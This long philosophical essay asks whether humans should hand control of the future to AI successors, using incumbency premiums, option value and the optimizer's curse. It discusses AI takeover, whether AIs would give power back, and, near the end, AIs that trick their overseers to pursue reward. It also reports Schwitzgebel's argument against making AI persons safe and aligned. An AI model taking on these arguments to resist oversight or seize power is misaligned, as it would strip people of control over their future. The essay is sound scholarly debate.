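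The best reply in the case of succession is that creators' duty to an AI doesn't require them to hand over control. Parents owe a child care and a fair start in life, but not control of the town. Schwitzgebel and Garza likewise ask creators to support an AI, or at least to send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. But it would be wrong to keep children obedient once they are adults. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that we generally shouldn't design AI persons to be safe and aligned, because self-respecting persons will sometimes act against others when their own interests warrant it. If so, humans who create AI persons may have to give them a real say in decisions, though this is much less than letting them decide how the future goes.

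In the reversed case, the AIs might have the duty. If they had grown the first humans on their planet from stored DNA, they would owe those humans something extra that they would not owe to human settlers from another star. Creators' duties therefore lower the standard for any successor that the incumbents made, and they favour AIs today because humans are building them.

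## The case for protecting who and what already exists

Loyalty to humans gives only humans a reason to resist AI succession, but another defence of the higher bar could also persuade someone with no ties to either side. Its supporters think that people and things that already exist have a claim to continue that merely possible replacements lack. If they are right, any incumbent deserves some protection from a successor that is only slightly better, and part of the incumbency premium s is justified.

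### Cherishing particular things

The best-known version comes from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argues for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something more valuable.

Suppose a sculptor could break up a statue worth 10 on some scale of beauty and use the marble for one worth 11. In a passage that Nebel (2021) discusses in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Cohen thinks that anyone who happily makes this swap has treated the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Someone who cares only about beauty should be pleased with the swap, but someone who values the statue itself will regret losing it, even if the world contains more beauty afterwards.

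Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or for its special relation to us, as a bride may value her own wedding dress. He thought both applied to humanity. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) quotes him as saying that we have reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain form of value, and a further reason because "they are us". The first reason doesn't depend on who is judging, whereas the further reason is partiality to one's own kind.

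Pugh and colleagues suspect that history matters more than Cohen allowed. They imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use its unique material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. Most of us would want to keep the *David*. But suppose instead that he has just made the *Eve* from leftover material and wants to destroy it to make something better. The case for letting him seems much stronger, because nobody has had time to admire the *Eve*. If this is right, a civilization's claim to continue grows with age, and AIs who had just taken over would have little claim.

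Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, states the rule as an inequality. If x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra weight the existing thing gets, we should replace it only if

y − x > Δ(x)

If something that already exists is worth 100 and its incumbency premium is 20, a successor must be worth more than 120 to justify replacing it. Someone who applies that premium may simply agree with Cohen.

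### When favouring the status quo is rational

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's principle to argue that it is sometimes fully rational to prefer something because it is the status quo. Nebel calls this disposition status quo bias whether or not it is rational, while Bostrom and Ord use the term only for irrational cases.

Many economists think our reasons for preferring things ultimately depend on what we want. Nebel argues that this theory makes it hard for them to condemn favouring the status quo. They might say that better-informed people would stop favouring it, but experimenters have found the bias even when people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. They might instead stipulate that ideal choosers don't know what the status quo is, but that assumes the bias is irrational without showing why.

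Critics might also say that it is arbitrary to care about which option happens to exist now. Nebel replies that "now" depends on when someone is thinking, just as "I" depends on who is thinking, yet most of us consider it rational to prefer what is better for ourselves. He thinks some preferences for the status quo are arbitrary, but only because nothing about the status quo itself supports them. People who think preferences need no such support can't use this explanation.

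On other theories, a preference is rational only if something about the options supports it. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without accidents or expense. Many would say Parliament has no reason to favour the left, because driving on the left isn't worth keeping for its own sake. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's children and later gives him ten more. But Job still had reason to want his first children to live, however good the later ones were.

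This also removes an apparent contradiction in refusing both swaps between humans and AIs. Someone can consistently prefer humans to AIs when humans are the incumbents (H ≻ₕ A) and AIs to humans when AIs are (A ≻ₐ H). These preferences would contradict each other only if both applied with the same incumbents. Nebel takes this notation from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who used it to describe how people choose. Cohen's principle explains why choosing this way might be reasonable.

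Nebel therefore treats the reversal test as a fallible way of detecting only irrational bias. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence can answer that either change would damage existing, valuable ways of life. Nebel says this only partly defends their position, because the reasons for raising intelligence may still be stronger. He also warns that people may use the principle of conserving existing value as a rationalization and give it too much weight, especially when the status quo includes injustice, which nobody has reason to conserve.

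One way to check for rationalization is to ask an opponent of succession what they want to protect, then describe a handover that leaves it intact. If they object just as strongly, they must have some other reason.

### Whether the principle is the bias in disguise

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a Bentham's Bulldog blog post, argues that people have an irrational bias towards the status quo and that Cohen's principle turns this bias into a theory. The suspicion is fair, since loss aversion alone could make us keep the slightly worse statue, just as it might make a student keep a mug.

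However, some of our conservative intuitions go against the status quo. Nebel imagines that scholars have found a second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, which is really a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and that destroying the fake would let them recover the lost original. He thinks they would have reason to destroy it. He also imagines All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, becoming a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want to undo the change straight away. A simple bias towards whatever exists would favour the fake book and the record label.

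These examples are a problem for Cohen too, because his principle gives us some reason to keep the fake if it has value of its own. Pleasure is another problem, because if I could exchange a pleasant sensation for a slightly more pleasant one, I would have no reason to keep the first.

Nebel suggests a narrower principle, object-affecting conservatism. If something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when and because its preservation is good for it. A replacement doesn't make up for the loss, because any good it has belongs to someone or something else. We also have no matching reason to create the replacement for its own sake, since on this view existing can't be better for it than never existing. The principle doesn't cover sensations, because we care about pleasure for the sake of the person who feels it.

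Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives the more modest explanation that we become attached to valuable things in our lives and that breaking these attachments is painful. Losing the old thing would then be an ordinary downside of change. In AI succession, the pain would be real, but much of it would end with the generation that felt it.

### Harm to people who exist

The argument is strongest when people are at risk. If AIs killed everyone and took over, billions of people would lose the rest of their lives. If humans stayed in charge, the AIs who would have replaced them would never exist, so they would lose nothing. This is the person-affecting argument against replacement.

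In the case of intelligence, Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would gain from a more capable younger generation. This reply also works for AI succession if the AIs treat existing people well, but it fails if the AIs kill people or leave them poor.

Bostrom and Ord also point out that few people would approve of deliberately selecting embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability. People who object must either care about more than benefits to those who will exist anyway, or think the choice would harm the existing population. Either reason would also seem to favour selecting for higher intelligence.

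Suppose two possible AI successor civilizations would treat us equally well, but one would be mildly content for 10,000 years and the other would flourish. On the strictest person-affecting view, we should be indifferent between them. Few people would accept that, so most must think the welfare of possible beings counts for something, even if it counts for less.

Suppose we give the welfare of existing people ten times as much weight as that of everyone who comes later. In the earlier example, a human-led future lasting 10,000 years was worth 100, with about 1 of those points coming from the next century. Let that 1 point stand for the rest of existing people's lives. With the extra weight, the human-led future scores 99 + 10 = 109. AIs who killed everyone would need a future worth more than 109, a premium of 9. But if AIs doubled the value of the rest of our lives, those lives would score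 20. Later beings would then need to contribute only 89 to match the human-led future, for a total of 91 before the extra weight.

Bostrom and Ord say the double reversal test already accounts for person-affecting considerations. This is doubtful for the story in which AIs take over during a disease, because different beings exist at the two stages. By the time the disease disappears, the AIs exist and could be harmed by losing their place. It may be right to keep them for their sake, but that gives a healthy society, where they don't yet exist, no reason to create them.

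### Succession without deaths

If people chose to have fewer children until only AIs were left, as Shiller proposes, nobody would die early, and the children who were never born would not be harmed. Some people would be sad to have no grandchildren, or to think that no human would ever read their books. These harms to existing people are far smaller than being killed.

The remaining loss is that of particular things, such as the human species, its languages and its institutions. Bader notes that Cohen's principle sometimes requires us to actively preserve a thing, not just avoid destroying it. Letting humanity dwindle could therefore be a mistake even if everyone freely chose it. This conclusion is demanding because it seems to give people a reason, perhaps a very weak one, to have children they don't want.

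It is also unclear whether humanity is the kind of thing that ought to last forever. Nebel thinks we have no reason to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing on a pavement indefinitely. It may be bad to cut a conversation short, but it needn't go on past its natural end. Some advocates of succession seem to see humanity this way, as one stage in a longer story. Their opponents probably see it more like a cathedral, which we should keep repairing for as long as we can.

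Humans might also survive and flourish under AI rule, in which case it would be harder to say what had been destroyed. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its character, though he accepted that it could change in some ways. Pugh and colleagues develop this into a distinction between organic changes, which respect a thing's history, and changes that break with it. Installing electricity at All Souls was an organic change, but putting up an incongruous glass tower in the main quad would not be, even if it were built slowly. So a handover to AIs wouldn't necessarily respect human civilization just because it took a century.

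If AIs kept our laws, languages and festivals going, the main loss would be collective self-government. That is probably worth cherishing for its own sake, unlike a convention such as driving on the left, because many people value running their own affairs even when they do it badly. But most individuals already have almost no influence over where civilization is heading, so their loss would be the knowledge that other humans are deciding.

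A person who cares about existing things might prefer AI rulers. Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen should have welcomed drugs that extend life, because they preserve people who already exist. Similarly, if humans went on clearing ancient forests and letting languages die out, while AIs would save both, Cohen's principle would give us a reason to hand power to them.

### An established AI civilization

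In the reversed case, the same principle protects the AIs. As Pugh and colleagues interpret Cohen, human nature deserves protection because it is the nature that actually exists, and if we had been very different, our different nature would have deserved protection instead. An AI civilization with its own history, friendships and works of art would have the same kind of claim to protection. Its members could be harmed by losing their lives or their way of life, while human settlers not yet born could not be harmed by never existing.

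If the AIs felt nothing, the person-affecting argument would probably not apply to them, but their civilization might still contain things worth preserving. Nebel is inclined to think that artworks and relationships are worth caring about for their own sakes, though he accepts that others may limit this to people and other sentient beings. On the narrower view, a civilization of unfeeling AIs would not be worth preserving for its own sake, so someone could consistently demand a premium of 20 from AIs who would replace humans and none from humans who would replace such AIs.

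The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. This might protect humanity but not the AIs, since people who had never encountered an AI civilization wouldn't be attached to it. Nebel objects that we have reason not to destroy a remote planet to make way for a more beautiful one, even if nobody has ever seen either. And if unfamiliarity excused us for destroying an AI civilization, it would equally excuse AIs who arrived here knowing nothing about us for destroying ours.

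Anyone who defends humanity because it already exists, but would displace an existing AI civilization that contained beings or things of equal value, needs a further reason. That reason might be partiality to humans. It might also be that the AIs gained their position unjustly, since Pugh and colleagues report that Cohen thought justice always outweighs the conservative bias.

Without such a reason, it can be wrong to make a change and later wrong to undo it. Bader objects that, on Cohen's view, we should lament the prospect of a replacement but be glad of it, or at least neutral, once it exists. But people's attitudes often change like this. A woman may have been right to try to save her first marriage and right, ten years later, to be glad of the children she had in her second.

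### Small and large improvements

Cohen did not say how strong the bias should be, and in a draft quoted in Harry's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), he asks readers not to expect him to say how it weighs against other considerations. He accepted that a large enough gain could justify a replacement, though we should still regret what we lost. With a premium of 20, a successor worth 110 would not justify replacement, but one worth 200 easily would.

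Even a premium of 20 points is hard to justify by the value of existing people alone. If the rest of their lives is worth about 1 point in 100, we would have to add twenty times that amount just because they already exist. Cultures and species could contribute more, because they might last for the whole 10,000 years.

But hardly anyone would kill a healthy person to create ten happier ones, or even a thousand, so we don't usually protect people just by assigning them extra value. Bader suggests that irreplaceability is better explained by existing things having a status we must respect than by their having extra value, which a large enough gain could outweigh. For people, such a status could forbid AIs from killing us even to bring about a vast improvement, but it would not rule out Shiller's voluntary succession. Protecting what exists is therefore a powerful objection to some ways of replacing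 humans, but where nobody dies or is coerced, it supports only a limited margin in humans' favor.

Even a limited premium for incumbents makes the choice of the first successor important, because, as Bader shows, a middling replacement can block a better one. Suppose humans are worth 100, one kind of AI would be worth 115 and another 130, and every incumbent gets a premium of 20. Humans should refuse the first kind and accept the second. But if they accept the first kind by mistake, the second would be an improvement of only 15, which is less than the premium, so the first kind should stay. People who give extra weight to whatever exists therefore have a reason to turn down a modest improvement if they expect a much better successor later.

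## The case from irreversibility

Even people who give no extra weight to what already exists can have a reason to turn down a promising successor. Waiting lets them learn more and still hand over power later, but if they hand it to AIs and can't get it back, they can't use what they learn afterwards to reverse the decision. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value, and they worked it out in the 1970s for decisions about land.

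### Forests and ring roads

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision whether to develop land when nobody yet knows how much preserving it will be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they have no aversion to risk.

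Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. An owner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but can't restore it after developing it. By the second period the owner will know which use is worth more. Let P be the later value of the land if preserved and D its later value if developed. An owner who waits and learns gets the larger of the two, whichever that turns out to be. An owner who goes by averages gets only the larger expected value. The option value is the difference:

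E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The value of being able to learn before deciding is never negative, because an owner can always ignore what they learn. Fisher concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have left this value out and used averages instead.

### The sum for a handover

Suppose human rule is worth 100. Handing over to AIs now yields 120 or 80 with equal chance, so it is also worth 100 in expectation, and someone who compares only those two figures might as well toss a coin. But suppose people could wait, find out which kind of AIs they have, and hand over only to the good kind. They would get 120 half the time and keep human rule the other half:

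0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 100 = 110

If the delay costs d, waiting is worth 110 − d.

People may also be able to undo a bad handover. If they succeed with probability r, handing over now is worth

0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × [r × 100 + (1 − r) × 80] = 100 + 10r

The advantage of waiting is therefore 10(1 − r) − d. If a bad handover is permanent (r = 0) and the delay loses nothing (d = 0), waiting gains 10 points. If people have an even chance of undoing a bad handover (r = 0.5) and the delay loses 2 points (d = 2), waiting gains 3. With the same delay, waiting gains nothing at r = 0.8, and at higher values of r people should hand over straight away.

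Economists use "option value" for two slightly different quantities: the value of learning, given that we preserve the forest, and the net value of preserving it (Traeger 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). If a handover is permanent, the first is 10 and the second is 10 − d, where d is the loss from waiting. Citing the first figure as a reason to wait leaves out that loss.

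Option value also grows with uncertainty. If the AIs would be worth either 150 or 50 and delay does no harm, waiting is worth 125, a gain of 25. If everyone knew the AIs would be worth exactly 100, waiting would gain nothing. So the argument should weaken as people learn more about their possible successors.

We can use this example to calculate how high the bar should be. Suppose we improve both kinds of AI by the same amount until people should hand over without waiting. If waiting loses nothing and a bad handover is permanent, the two kinds must be worth 140 and 100, or 120 in expectation. The required margin is 20, the same as the incumbency premium in the earlier example, but here we don't have to assume that people are attached to anything. If waiting reduces the value by 2, the margin falls to 16. If people also have an even chance of undoing a bad handover, it falls to 12.

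Unlike Cohen's margin, this one expires. Once people know they have the good kind of AI, they have no reason to demand more than 100. The margin also disappears if the estimate for the human-led future already includes the chance that humans will hand over later. That future is then worth 110 rather than 100, and adding a margin would count the option twice.

### What the sum assumes

This calculation assumes that people learn everything they need to know. Suppose instead that their test correctly identifies an AI as good or bad 75% of the time. AIs that pass are worth 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110 on average, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 100 = 105, and the option value is half what it was. If bad AIs could always pass the test, waiting for its result would add no value.

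The argument from irreversibility also assumes that people will learn more by waiting, whatever they do in the meantime. This is plausible when the decision is whether to cut down a forest, since biologists can study the forest while it stands. But people might be able to find out how AIs govern only by letting them govern. If so, people would learn less from another decade of human rule than from letting AIs run a city for a few years, provided that people could end the trial.

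*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* examines when the prospect of learning more should make people more cautious about irreversible choices. It should if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. That is true here, because knowing which AIs they have is worth 10 points to people who can still choose and nothing to people who can't. This reasoning can fail for people who are very reluctant to trade welfare at one time for welfare at another, but that problem doesn't arise here because the calculation just adds up value over time.

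The value of human rule is also held fixed in the calculation, but it may change while people wait. A safe delay loses little. If civilization lasts 10,000 years, as in the earlier example, and good AIs would improve it by 20%, then waiting a century loses 0.2 points if the AIs are good, or 0.1 points on average. But if waiting brings a risk of about 9% that a war or a rogue AI destroys everything, the expected loss cancels the whole 10-point gain from waiting.

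The OECD's account of this method notes that both sides of a decision can involve irreversible losses. A dam may permanently destroy a valley, but money spent on a specialized fishing fleet can't be recovered either. Similarly, human extinction while we delayed a handover to AI would be as permanent as a bad handover.

Finally, waiting helps only if a handover remains possible later. Bentham's Bulldog worries that preventing a handover in the short term lowers the odds that one will ever happen. On his figures, that would be a large loss. Suppose there is an even chance that AIs would produce a future worth 10,000 or one worth nothing. Handing over now is worth 5,000, and waiting to find out is worth 5,050. Waiting adds only 1%, so people should hand over now if it carries much more than a 1% risk of closing off the handover for good. On these figures, a long delay would need another benefit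 to justify it, such as time to make the AIs better.

Keeping the choice open can also be dangerous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that option value comes with "option disvalue". If people turn down decent AIs this decade, a government may hand power to worse ones in the next.

### The same sum with AIs in charge

Now suppose AIs are the incumbents, with a future worth 100, and humans are possible successors whose rule would be worth either 120 or 80. If the AIs wait to learn which kind humans are, and step aside only for the good kind, they get 110 − d. If they step aside now, they get 100 + 10r, where r is the probability that bad human rulers give power back or lose it. The advantage of waiting is again 10(1 − r) − d, so an AI civilization should be just as cautious about handing power to us. A person therefore passes the reversal test if they refuse both swaps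 at equal value because neither is easy to reverse.

The protection is equal only if the two sides are equally willing to let go of power. So far the sum has taken for granted that incumbents who wait will hand over if the successor proves better. Let g be the probability that they really do. Waiting is then worth 100 + 10g − d, and its advantage over handing over now is

10(g − r) − d

Suppose humans would give up power in 70% of the cases where they should, and AIs in 30%. When humans are in charge, g is 0.7 and r is 0.3, so waiting gains 4 points, minus the loss from delay. When AIs are in charge, g is 0.3 and r is 0.7, so waiting loses 4 points, plus the loss from delay. Humans should therefore keep power for now, while AIs should give it up at once. A person with these beliefs would refuse to replace humans with AIs but agree to replace AIs with humans. This looks like a preference for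 humans, but they only want power to start with whoever is more likely to give it up.

If the percentages were reversed, the same reasoning would favour AIs in both cases. Much of the argument from irreversibility therefore depends on whether humans or AIs would be less willing to change course once in power.

### Would humans ever hand over?

In his reversed argument, Bentham's Bulldog questions whether power in human hands is any safer than power that AIs might pass back. He is in effect doubting that g is close to 1.

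One reason for that doubt is his point that people tend to ignore unwelcome moral advice, just as those who decide that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it. The errors that last longest will tend to be the ones people are least willing to correct, because people will already have accepted the easier advice. So humans may be most reluctant to hand over control when doing so would do the most good.

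AI could make human rule harder to dislodge, too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime might use it to entrench itself. AI could sift vast data to identify dissenters, and AI supporters could be permanently loyal, unlike human supporters. Advanced AI might also let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. A world government with these tools would have no foreign competitors and might keep its constitution for an extremely long time. In the past, even brutal regimes depended on soldiers and officials who could change their minds, so history probably makes human rule look more reversible than it will be.

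That is a serious objection to complacency about human rule, but it applies most strongly to rule by a small group with obedient AIs, which people can try to prevent without giving AIs power of their own. An electorate that still changes its government every few years much more plausibly keeps the future open.

Bentham's Bulldog's own forecast also suggests a reply to him. He thinks AIs will probably make most important decisions in the long run whatever we intend, because they will be much more capable and because selection pressures will favour those who defer to them. If so, moving from human to AI rule would be easier than the reverse. A company or country that let AIs decide would outcompete one that didn't, and others would follow, but no such pressure would push AIs to hand power to slower and less capable humans.

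This suggests that humans are unlikely to keep control forever, which is a reason to worry less about waiting. But it doesn't show that they would hand over at the right time or to the right AIs. Competition favors whichever AIs win, whether or not they are better, while g is the probability of handing over when the successor is actually better. People could drift into being ruled by a kind of AI they would have rejected if asked. Keeping the option valuable therefore requires both resisting that drift and remaining willing to hand over one day.

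### Would AIs give power back?

Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be reversible. He suggests a legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control, and he would train AIs to be very wary of locking anything in. He finds this promising partly because AI models' answers to questions about lock-in already seem to show more concern than most humans have. But those answers are weak evidence of how the models would act if they had power.

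A deeper difficulty is that r concerns only bad handovers. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the claim that humanity should avoid extinction because people can always decide later whether to carry on. It argues that in the worst futures nobody will have both the power and the goodwill to make that decision. The same problem arises with AI rulers. Those who would return power on request are mostly the ones we would have no need to remove, so their willingness to return it does not affect r.

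However, some bad handovers would be honest mistakes, in which well-meaning AIs might govern poorly or come to think that humans had been wrong to put them in charge. In *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, Nardo (2026) argues that AIs who came to think this might return decisions to humans, and considers a return likely enough that people should not dismantle their own institutions during a handover. Suppose half of all bad handovers were honest mistakes and the AIs reversed 90% of them, while hostile AIs never gave anything back. Then r would be 0.45, and waiting would still gain 5.5 points, minus any loss from the delay. Reversibility would help, but people would still need to know what the AIs are like.

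Whether humans could instead compel AIs to give power back depends on what they have handed over. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over decisions when they let AIs act without asking first, and trust when they rely on AIs not to betray them even though the AIs could. If an AI ran the economy but humans kept a working off switch, they would have handed over decisions but not trust, and r might be high. Once AIs control the courts, the police and the power stations, a constitutional right to dismiss them works only if they are willing to obey it.

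Even a right that AIs respect may be hard to use. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on the use of AI in organizations, draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A minister who picks from three options drafted by an AI has formal authority over the choice, but the AI decided what the options were and how to describe them. If one of the options is ending AI rule, the minister will learn about its drawbacks from the AI.

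People may also forget how to govern. One reader of Nardo's post argued that institutions can formally survive after the people in them have lost the competence to take control. During a handover, humans would mostly review proposals, but people learn to judge difficult work by doing similar work themselves. The loss would be hard to notice, because reviewers can go on sounding competent for years. A successful handover makes the problem worse, because nothing goes wrong to reveal it and keeping people ready to take over seems a waste of money.

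*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses the term "reversibility threshold" for the point beyond which ordinary institutions can't rebuild lost human capacity. Past it, retraining people would require so much money over so long a period that no institution would find it rational to pay. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, but it probably depends on how fast AIs improve and how much people have delegated to them. The paper also warns that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions can speed up the loss of capacity, because they make further delegation look legitimate even when almost no objection succeeds.

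Loss of skill makes a return less valuable as well as less likely. If people who took back control could manage a future worth only 90, undoing a bad handover would recover 10 points instead of 20. Handing over now would then be worth 100 + 5r, so even with a guaranteed right of return, waiting would be worth 5 points more, before subtracting what is lost by waiting.

Many people think the effects of our actions fade over a long enough time, so perhaps none of this is permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses this objection at length. If bad AI rule would always collapse or reform within a few centuries, a mistaken handover would matter little over 10,000 years. But the same would be true of bad human rule, so the case for hurrying would weaken as well as the case for waiting. It would also be odd to rely on this objection if the rulers were AIs, who needn't age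 or die and might copy themselves exactly.

### Handing over what people can take back

The formula suggests a middle course of handing over the decisions that people could easily reverse and keeping the rest. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes something close to this, with humans keeping authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources, and whether AI systems may expand themselves. AIs could set train timetables or run a tax office, but they would need human approval to release a self-replicating machine or take over the electricity grid.

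It won't always be obvious which decisions belong on the list. Each step in a long series can be reversible while the series as a whole is not, as when a firm replaces one experienced employee at a time until nobody remembers how the work was done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly treats disempowerment as permanent only when people lose the practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AIs operate, however many tasks they have delegated. By that standard, people could delegate a great deal for a while, but they would have to use their power to revise these arrangements often enough to know that it still worked, perhaps by running a ministry without AI for a month each year.

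A power to reverse the handover can also do harm, because people can use it by mistake. Let w be the probability that they undo a good handover, which would lose 20 points. Handing over now is then worth 100 + 10r − 10w. If people are as likely to dismiss good AIs as bad ones, r equals w and the right to dismiss them is worth nothing. Bentham's Bulldog has reason to fear this, since he expects wise AIs to give unpopular advice. The procedure for removing the AIs would also be an obvious target for anyone planning a coup.

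In an interview on Forethought's podcast, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether a handover should be reversible or whether humans should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to get past the Sirens. Odysseus knew beforehand that the song would mislead him, so he could be sure that any wish to be untied would be a mistake. People who hand power to AIs and later want it back might be giving in to temptation, or they might have learned something important about their new rulers. Until they have a way to tell which, they have good reason to keep the handover reversible.

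## The case from uncertainty about AI values

Waiting to learn more helps only if people can find out enough before they have to decide. They may have to choose while still very unsure what AIs value, and this could lead them to demand more of AI successors for either of two reasons. They may expect an AI-led future to turn out worse than the best estimate suggests, or they may accept the estimate but want a better expected outcome to make up for the risk. Similarly, one used-car buyer might offer less because the seller's description is probably too favorable, while another might believe the description but offer less because they couldn't afford a breakdown.

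### Discounting a favourable estimate

Suppose a human-led future is worth 100, and people's initial estimate (the prior) for a future led by some new AI is about 60. Researchers then study the AI and report that a future it led would be worth 100. If their study is exactly as imprecise as the prior, people should give the two estimates equal weight and expect 80. For people to expect 100, the researchers would have to report 140.

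The general rule is a weighted average:

expected value = w × report + (1 − w) × prior

w = P / (P + E)

P is the variance of the prior, which measures how widely the true values of such AIs might vary, and E is the variance of the errors in such studies. With a prior mean of 60, the report has to reach 60 + 40/w before people should expect 100. If the typical error is half the typical difference between AIs, w is 0.8 and a report of 110 is enough. If the typical error is twice that difference, w is 0.2 and the report has to reach 260.

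Someone who insists on 140 for this reason may neither prefer humans nor dislike risk. They ask for 140 on paper because they expect it to mean 100 in fact. Under the same rule, they should also adjust bad reports upward, so a report of 20 should lead them to expect 40. A person who marks down every promising report about AIs but takes every alarming one at face value is not following this rule.

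An earlier example showed that distrust of forecasts about AIs can look like a preference for humans. In the reversed case, it can also look like status quo bias. Suppose the AI incumbents know as little about humans as we know about AIs, and they also start from 60. Anyone advising them should require a report of 140 before letting humans take over. With both thresholds at 140, the earlier equations give an incumbency premium of 40 and no human preference. An adviser who already knows humans well would accept them at 100 but still require 140 from new AIs. The equations then give a premium of 20 and a human preference of 20, though the adviser may have neither.

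If we stipulate that two futures have the same expected value, uncertainty about AI values can't justify requiring the AI future to be better than ours, because expected value already includes the discount for that uncertainty. Someone who replies that the estimate for the AIs is probably too high is rejecting the stipulation. They may be right to reject it in practice, where we don't know the true expected values and may have only a company's report to go on. The higher standard then applies to the evidence that the AI future would be as good as ours, without requiring that future to be better.

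The estimate for the human-led future needs the same adjustment. Nobody has seen a human civilization with very advanced technology last 10,000 years, and the people forecasting one are human. If the figure of 100 were also a hopeful report, and a fair prior for humans were 80 and equally uncertain, people should expect 90 from human rule. An AI would then need a report of 120 instead of 140 to match it.

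### Picking the best of many candidates

People have a further reason to distrust high estimates when they choose among several possible successors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the highest one is more likely to be too high.

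*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example that shows how large the effect can be. If three options are equally good, the one that looks best will appear better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the errors. With 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations. So if companies proposed 30 AI successors, all worth 100, and the errors had a standard deviation of 20, the one that looked best would appear to be worth about 140.

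This favors the more speculative options most. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects, half of them well studied and half speculative, with errors four times as large in the speculative projects' estimates. The two groups were equally good on average, but picking the project with the highest estimate meant picking a speculative one 93% of the time, and this was usually a mistake. Choosing only among the well-studied projects saved nearly twice as many lives. Smith and Winkler's correction, the weighted average described above, led to a well-studied project 90% of the time and did better than any of the uncorrected strategies.

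As titotal points out, more uncertainty doesn't always call for a bigger discount, because the weight an estimate deserves depends on the ratio between the errors and the real differences. An AI-led future looks like the speculative project here, and a human-led one like the well-studied project. But if estimates of AI-led futures have errors twice as large, and those futures also really vary twice as much, both sets of estimates deserve the same weight.

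This is especially important for very large claims. Bentham's Bulldog's guesses imply that the best handover would be worth more than 10,000 on this scale. Starting from 60, an estimate of 10,000 gives an expected value above 100 unless w is below about 0.4%. For w to be that low, errors would have to be nearly 16 times as large as the real differences, which a sceptic might well believe. The weighted average also assumes bell-shaped distributions, and someone who believes that a few possible futures are enormously better than the rest should discount high estimates less. The disagreement is then about whether such futures are possible, which the formula can't settle.

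Nobody has observed how good an AI civilization turned out to be, so we have no record of past forecasts from which to estimate P and E. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complained that adjusting the estimates only produces more estimates. That seems too dismissive, since a rough correction is often better than none. But without such a record, two careful people could apply the same rule and reach quite different bars.

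People who discount an estimate for uncertainty should at least avoid discounting it twice for the same reason. titotal describes how the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. An extra correction for the optimizer's curse would penalize the same weakness again. Similarly, someone whose estimate for an AI-led future already allows for overconfident forecasters has no reason to demand a further margin for that overconfidence.

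### Where a low prior comes from

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the prior. With a prior of 100, a report of 100 would be enough. If people's prior for AIs is low because of prejudice, the result will reflect that prejudice while looking like a statistical finding.

In 2023, AI researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett debated online how much value would be lost if AIs took over. Greenblatt guessed that handing the universe to aliens would preserve 50–90% of the value of human control, while AIs seizing power would preserve 10–30%. He also said he would be fairly happy to hand the universe to dogs if someone had raised them to human intelligence by a reasonable process.

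Barnett found it bizarre to rate aliens so far above AIs, and suspected a bias towards evolved or biological beings. AIs learn from human data, and people will try hard to give them good values. Aliens would have had neither advantage. To Barnett, choosing aliens over AIs was a bit like choosing aliens over our own genetically engineered descendants.

Greenblatt said his ideal future would probably devote very few resources to literal humans, so he was not defending humans as such. He said a trillionth of all resources would be enough to let everyone live as long as they liked and keep human civilization going. His low figure for AIs came from how he expected companies to train them. He imagined companies training an AI on the equivalent of 100 million years of reading, mostly of poor text, and then selecting very hard for getting results. Such a process might favour AIs that tricked their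 overseers and pursued reward ruthlessly. Greenblatt thought this scenario somewhat worse than the typical case, and believed developers could make predictably better AIs by training them differently.

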